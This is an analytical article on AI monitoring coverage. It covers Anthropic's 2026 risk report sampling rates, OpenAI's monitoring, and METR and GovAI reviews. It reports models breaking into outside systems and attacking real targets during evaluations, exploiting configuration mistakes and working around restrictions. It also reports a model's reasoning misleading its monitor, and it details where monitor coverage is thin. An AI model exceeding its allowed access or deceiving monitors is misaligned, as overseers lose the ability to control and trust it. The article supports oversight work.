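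Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* in August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report's appendix on monitoring separates blocking measures, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes, from monitors that read the traffic afterwards.

The company uses two of its own models as monitors. Claude Opus 4.6 receives only the agent's output, while Claude Opus 4.8 also receives the prompt, which for an agent usually includes the earlier steps of the run. The first three columns of the table are based on the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The last two columns give the number of bad items a class must contain before the monitor is likely to read one of them.

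| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Bad items for a 50% chance | Bad items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent programs | Output only | All | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 | 11 |
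| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | about 346 | about 1,500 |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 3,500 | about 15,000 |

An API is the interface other software uses to call a model. The last two columns use the formula for catching at least one bad run and assume perfect recall. At 80% recall, the figures for the 0.2% class rise to about 430 and 1,900.

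Anthropic's classes mostly describe the technical form of the traffic, such as which program the agent runs in and whether it uses tools. Form is easy to record and gives some indication of harm, since an agent with tools can delete files and a chat answer can't. But the sampling rates also imply a judgement about how much harm each class can do. Under sampling in proportion to size, rates of 25% for coding agents' tool calls and 0.2% for other tool-using traffic would be right only if a bad item in the first class did 125 times as much harm as one in the second. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 don't support that ratio, because the most serious ones came from security evaluations, not ordinary coding.

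For agents, several of these rates are shares of single outputs or tool calls. A run contains many of both, so a long run is more likely to be checked than a short one. The monitor that reads prompts samples only a quarter of the significant tool calls, but about half of the tokens from agent programs reach it at some point, probably because a check late in a run also includes the earlier steps.

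A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to Anthropic's AI control researchers, who study how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

### What sampling at 0.2% can catch

According to the commentary, all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic wrote in its August 31 post that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them as they happened, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The post does not give the sampling rate.

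If Anthropic sampled 0.2% of whole runs, it had a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the seven runs in which its models broke into outside systems. The chance would have been 30% with a 5% sample and 87% with a 25% sample.

The odds are better if the monitor sampled single model calls. Anthropic reports that each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent that called the model every two minutes would make 300 to 1,020 calls in that time, so the monitor would have a 45% to 87% chance of reading at least one call from a given run. The chance of a useful check would be lower, because a check before the break-in might find nothing wrong. A company that publishes a sampling rate should therefore also publish what it samples.

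Checking a fixed percentage of runs works especially badly for small batches of dangerous work. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models that were deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet without being told to. A 0.2% sample would have had a 2% chance of including at least one of those ten runs, while reading 31 runs at random would have had a 95% chance. The transcripts belonged to the institute, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed them when it published its report. The arithmetic would be the same for any company's own tests, which supports setting the minimum for small classes as a number of checks rather than a percentage.

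According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is low partly because a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so often before succeeding that it would get caught at least once. The argument's strength depends on the coverage rate. If signs of the plan appeared in 50 separate runs, a monitor with perfect recall that read 5% of all runs would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of them, but one that read 0.2% would have only a 10% chance.

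Mowshowitz also doubts the argument because signs of a dangerous plan may look much like the minor misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate, in which case reading them would not be enough. He also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation runs, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

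### Work outside the monitored traffic

A sampling rate applies only to traffic that enters the monitoring system. Anthropic found two large bodies of work that lacked the normal checks.

The larger one was the contractor traffic described in the first section, 133 million exchanges over 11 months without classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic had left this pipeline out of its February 2026 risk report, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), so the coverage rates in that report did not include it.

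In the later review, Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. The Next Web reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers to test the model. Anthropic's staff then read the remaining 62 and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

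That is strong evidence against widespread misuse, though its strength depends on Sonnet 5's recall. It also came months too late to stop harmful answers from reaching anyone. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Such a person had no chance of being detected at the time.

Anthropic's main reassurance is that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over several weeks. Repetition helps if a monitor reads some of the traffic. A monitor that reads 5% of conversations has a 64% chance of reading at least one of 20 harmful ones. If no conversations are monitored, repetition makes no difference until someone searches the raw records.

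In the contractor case, one setting had turned off both the blocking and the record of flags. In an October article in its *Updates*, METR argues that companies should treat their observability tools, which show what their systems are doing, as security-critical infrastructure. It is concerned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The contractor case shows that an ordinary configuration error can have a similar effect.

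The second gap was in the security evaluations. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The break-in happened in January, so it had gone undiscovered for about seven months.

Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from training environments, sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to security.

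Sampling from a well-chosen traffic class can make checks much more likely to find bad runs. The first three incidents occurred in six runs, or one in about 23,500 of the first set of transcripts. In the wider set, where the scan found no other cases as serious, the seven bad runs were one in 69 million. Restricting a random sample to evaluations with internet access would have made each check almost 3,000 times as likely to find a bad run.

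However, Anthropic could not have used this class at the time, because it believed the evaluations had no internet access. The models were told the same in their prompts. An operator should therefore use the network log, as well as its understanding of how the environment is set up, to assign runs to classes. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so classing runs by who built the environment may also be useful.

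In both cases, the work ran without safeguards that protect ordinary customer traffic. The security evaluations left them out on purpose, because evaluators need to measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. When a company exempts some work from blocking, it should raise the coverage rate of its other checks on that work, because those checks have to catch everything the blocking would have stopped.

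### Changes after the incidents

On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of agentic work that its frontier models do inside the company. It did not give the new sampling rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much this improved detection. If the monitors now read all of the traffic they previously sampled at 0.2%, they would read even a single bad run, whereas at 5% it would take 14 bad runs for an even chance of reading at least one. Anthropic also did not describe the agentic work that this monitoring still leaves out.

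For evaluations, the more important change was a real-time classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay that made the January incident so hard to find, but only for behaviour the classifier can recognise.

Anthropic built a similar classifier for its training environments. Blocking during training may teach a model to avoid being flagged without giving up the behaviour, if the model loses its reward whenever the classifier flags it. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid that incentive, and kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them or an updated classifier was ready.

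Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources it was not supposed to use. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but no outside system was compromised as a result. The company is now adding controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, as happened with the deleted jobs described in the first section.

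Outside testers have to do some of the monitoring. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asked them to run a monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to give that monitor a description of what the exercise allows. Without that description, a monitor can't easily distinguish an authorised attack on a test machine from an unauthorised attack on a company. Anthropic's coverage of this work now depends partly on whether its partners keep their commitments to take these steps.

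Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days. It had seen attacks in which someone used a stolen account or key against the customer that owned it. It caught several only by comparing many requests over time, so these records were more useful together than separately. The change disadvantages customers who now have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data.

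### OpenAI's 99.9% and METR's estimate

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, and it read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI had not yet found a real case of sabotage or scheming, but it had found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task.

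When the strongest model is used as a monitor, it may share the faults of the agents it checks. OpenAI researchers accept that collusion is a concern, and they check each run with several monitors, including older models.

The remaining 0.1% consisted mainly of agents in custom or local set-ups. The monitoring never covers these set-ups, so a small class of agents has no checks despite the high average.

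In *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, Cross (2026) reports that METR later estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agentic traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring as of July 21, 2026. The estimate is substantially uncertain in both directions.

METR's range does not contradict OpenAI's figure, because the two cover different traffic. OpenAI counted coding traffic in March, while METR's range covers agentic work through a particular interface, only from the strongest models, and four months later. METR's estimate of 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the closest match to OpenAI's figure. METR also estimated how much traffic was eligible for monitoring, which is an upper limit on how much a monitor reads. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026)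 adds that the exercise did not assess changes OpenAI was making at the time.

By METR's figures, 0.8% of Codex traffic was not eligible for monitoring, compared with 6% to 25% of the other agentic traffic. An operator with those rates would gain more from connecting the other agentic traffic to its monitors than from covering the remaining 0.8% of Codex traffic.

Comparing OpenAI's 99.9% with Anthropic's 0.2% is also misleading. For the most similar work, Anthropic read every output with extended reasoning from common agent programs, but without the prompt. It read a quarter of the significant tool calls with the prompt. OpenAI's figure suggests that it monitored coding more fully, but Anthropic published rates for more kinds of traffic, including those where its coverage was poor. Judging companies by their lowest published rate would give them a reason to publish only their highest.

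The 30-minute limit also covers only part of the delay. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that, by OpenAI's own account, an OpenAI team had seen the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. The significance of this was not escalated. The office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner had also noticed unusual activity before July 23, a question Anthropic had not answered in its first reply.

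### Tests with synthetic attacks

Besides coverage rates, companies need to know how well a monitor detects problems in the material it checks. Because real sabotage is rare or unknown, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, the specially built transcripts mentioned in the first section.

GovAI, which reviewed these tests, recommends that companies publish five things:

1. the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
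2. the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring pipeline sends to human review;
3. the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection;
5. evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks the company fears.

GovAI words the fifth item as a duty to make the attacks realistic, but outsiders can judge their realism only if the company describes them. The first three items multiply to give the detection probability. Suppose a company monitors 25% of a class, its pipeline sends 60% of synthetic attacks to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 80% of those. The detection probability is 12%. If the company replaced the last two figures with the 90% of attacks that its first monitor flagged, a reader would multiply 25% by 90% and get almost 23%.

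The second item is especially important at Anthropic because people can read so few runs. Its monitors flag about 100,000 runs a week, and later filters pass about 50 of them to a person. If the filters chose at random, a flagged attack would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a reviewer. They surely do much better than that, but how much better can't be worked out from the first monitor's recall. Reviewers can also dismiss an attack that reaches them, as Anthropic's reviewers did with true flags on training environments.

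OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, if 100 runs are bad and employees report only the ten most obvious, a monitor that catches those ten and 30 of the other 90 has a recall of 100% on the reported cases but 40% overall.

Real incidents make better tests than transcripts written for testing, but there are few of them. Anthropic ran its new monitors on its own incidents. In the Claude Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning misled a monitor that reviewed the run afterward, a failure that might not have appeared in transcripts written for a test. Anthropic also simulated the incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulations, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

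An operator could use such simulations to create test cases. At those rates, 100 runs would produce 30 to 80 transcripts in which the model itself chose how to misbehave. These cases might differ from real ones. Anthropic warns that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its after-the-fact monitoring. Google and Meta took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that was an outside assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside four companies, not a schedule of coverage rates like Anthropic's.

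### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, though only as a best guess. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

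A company that is safe mainly because its models cannot yet carry out a catastrophic plan will need higher monitoring coverage or recall once they can, even if nothing else changes.

The review was fairly light. Its only source was the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. The company removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, could also have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

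METR had extensive non-public data for the second part. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

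The wider access is part of a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September. He called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not others joined. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff this kind of access, along with company hardware and office space, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

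Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with banks fails. According to Gyges, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. It is also too close to the companies, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The new terms answer part of this criticism, because a company can no longer suppress an unwelcome analysis. They don't give METR a bank supervisor's legal powers, so it can report a low coverage rate but cannot order Anthropic to raise it.

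Anthropic's own commitments may not fill that gap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin objects that the company's new compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Outside auditors have little capacity compared with the traffic. Between March and November 2026, METR published eight reviews, tests or evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and systems. One staff member spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal monitoring, and two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's, with access to the code and interviews with about a dozen employees. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so a shortage of experienced staff may now limit it more than money does.

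Six auditors reading at the pace of the invented operator's reviewers would finish 240 runs a week, or 1,920 in eight weeks, the initial length of METR's separate investigation into Anthropic's incidents. If all of those runs were clean, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.16% of runs were bad. At 50 million transcripts a week, that would allow for as many as 78,000 bad ones each week.

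Auditors can do more by testing the monitoring system than by reading ordinary runs. They can compare the list of monitored traffic with network and billing records to look for unmonitored work. Just gathering transcripts for METR exposed a set that Anthropic's own search had missed.

Outsiders currently have few precise claims to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not usually make structured, standardised statements about risk that others could verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. GovAI's figures are more modest and easier to verify. Auditors could plant 100 synthetic attacks in a company's traffic and estimate the share that reached a reviewer to within about 10 percentage points.
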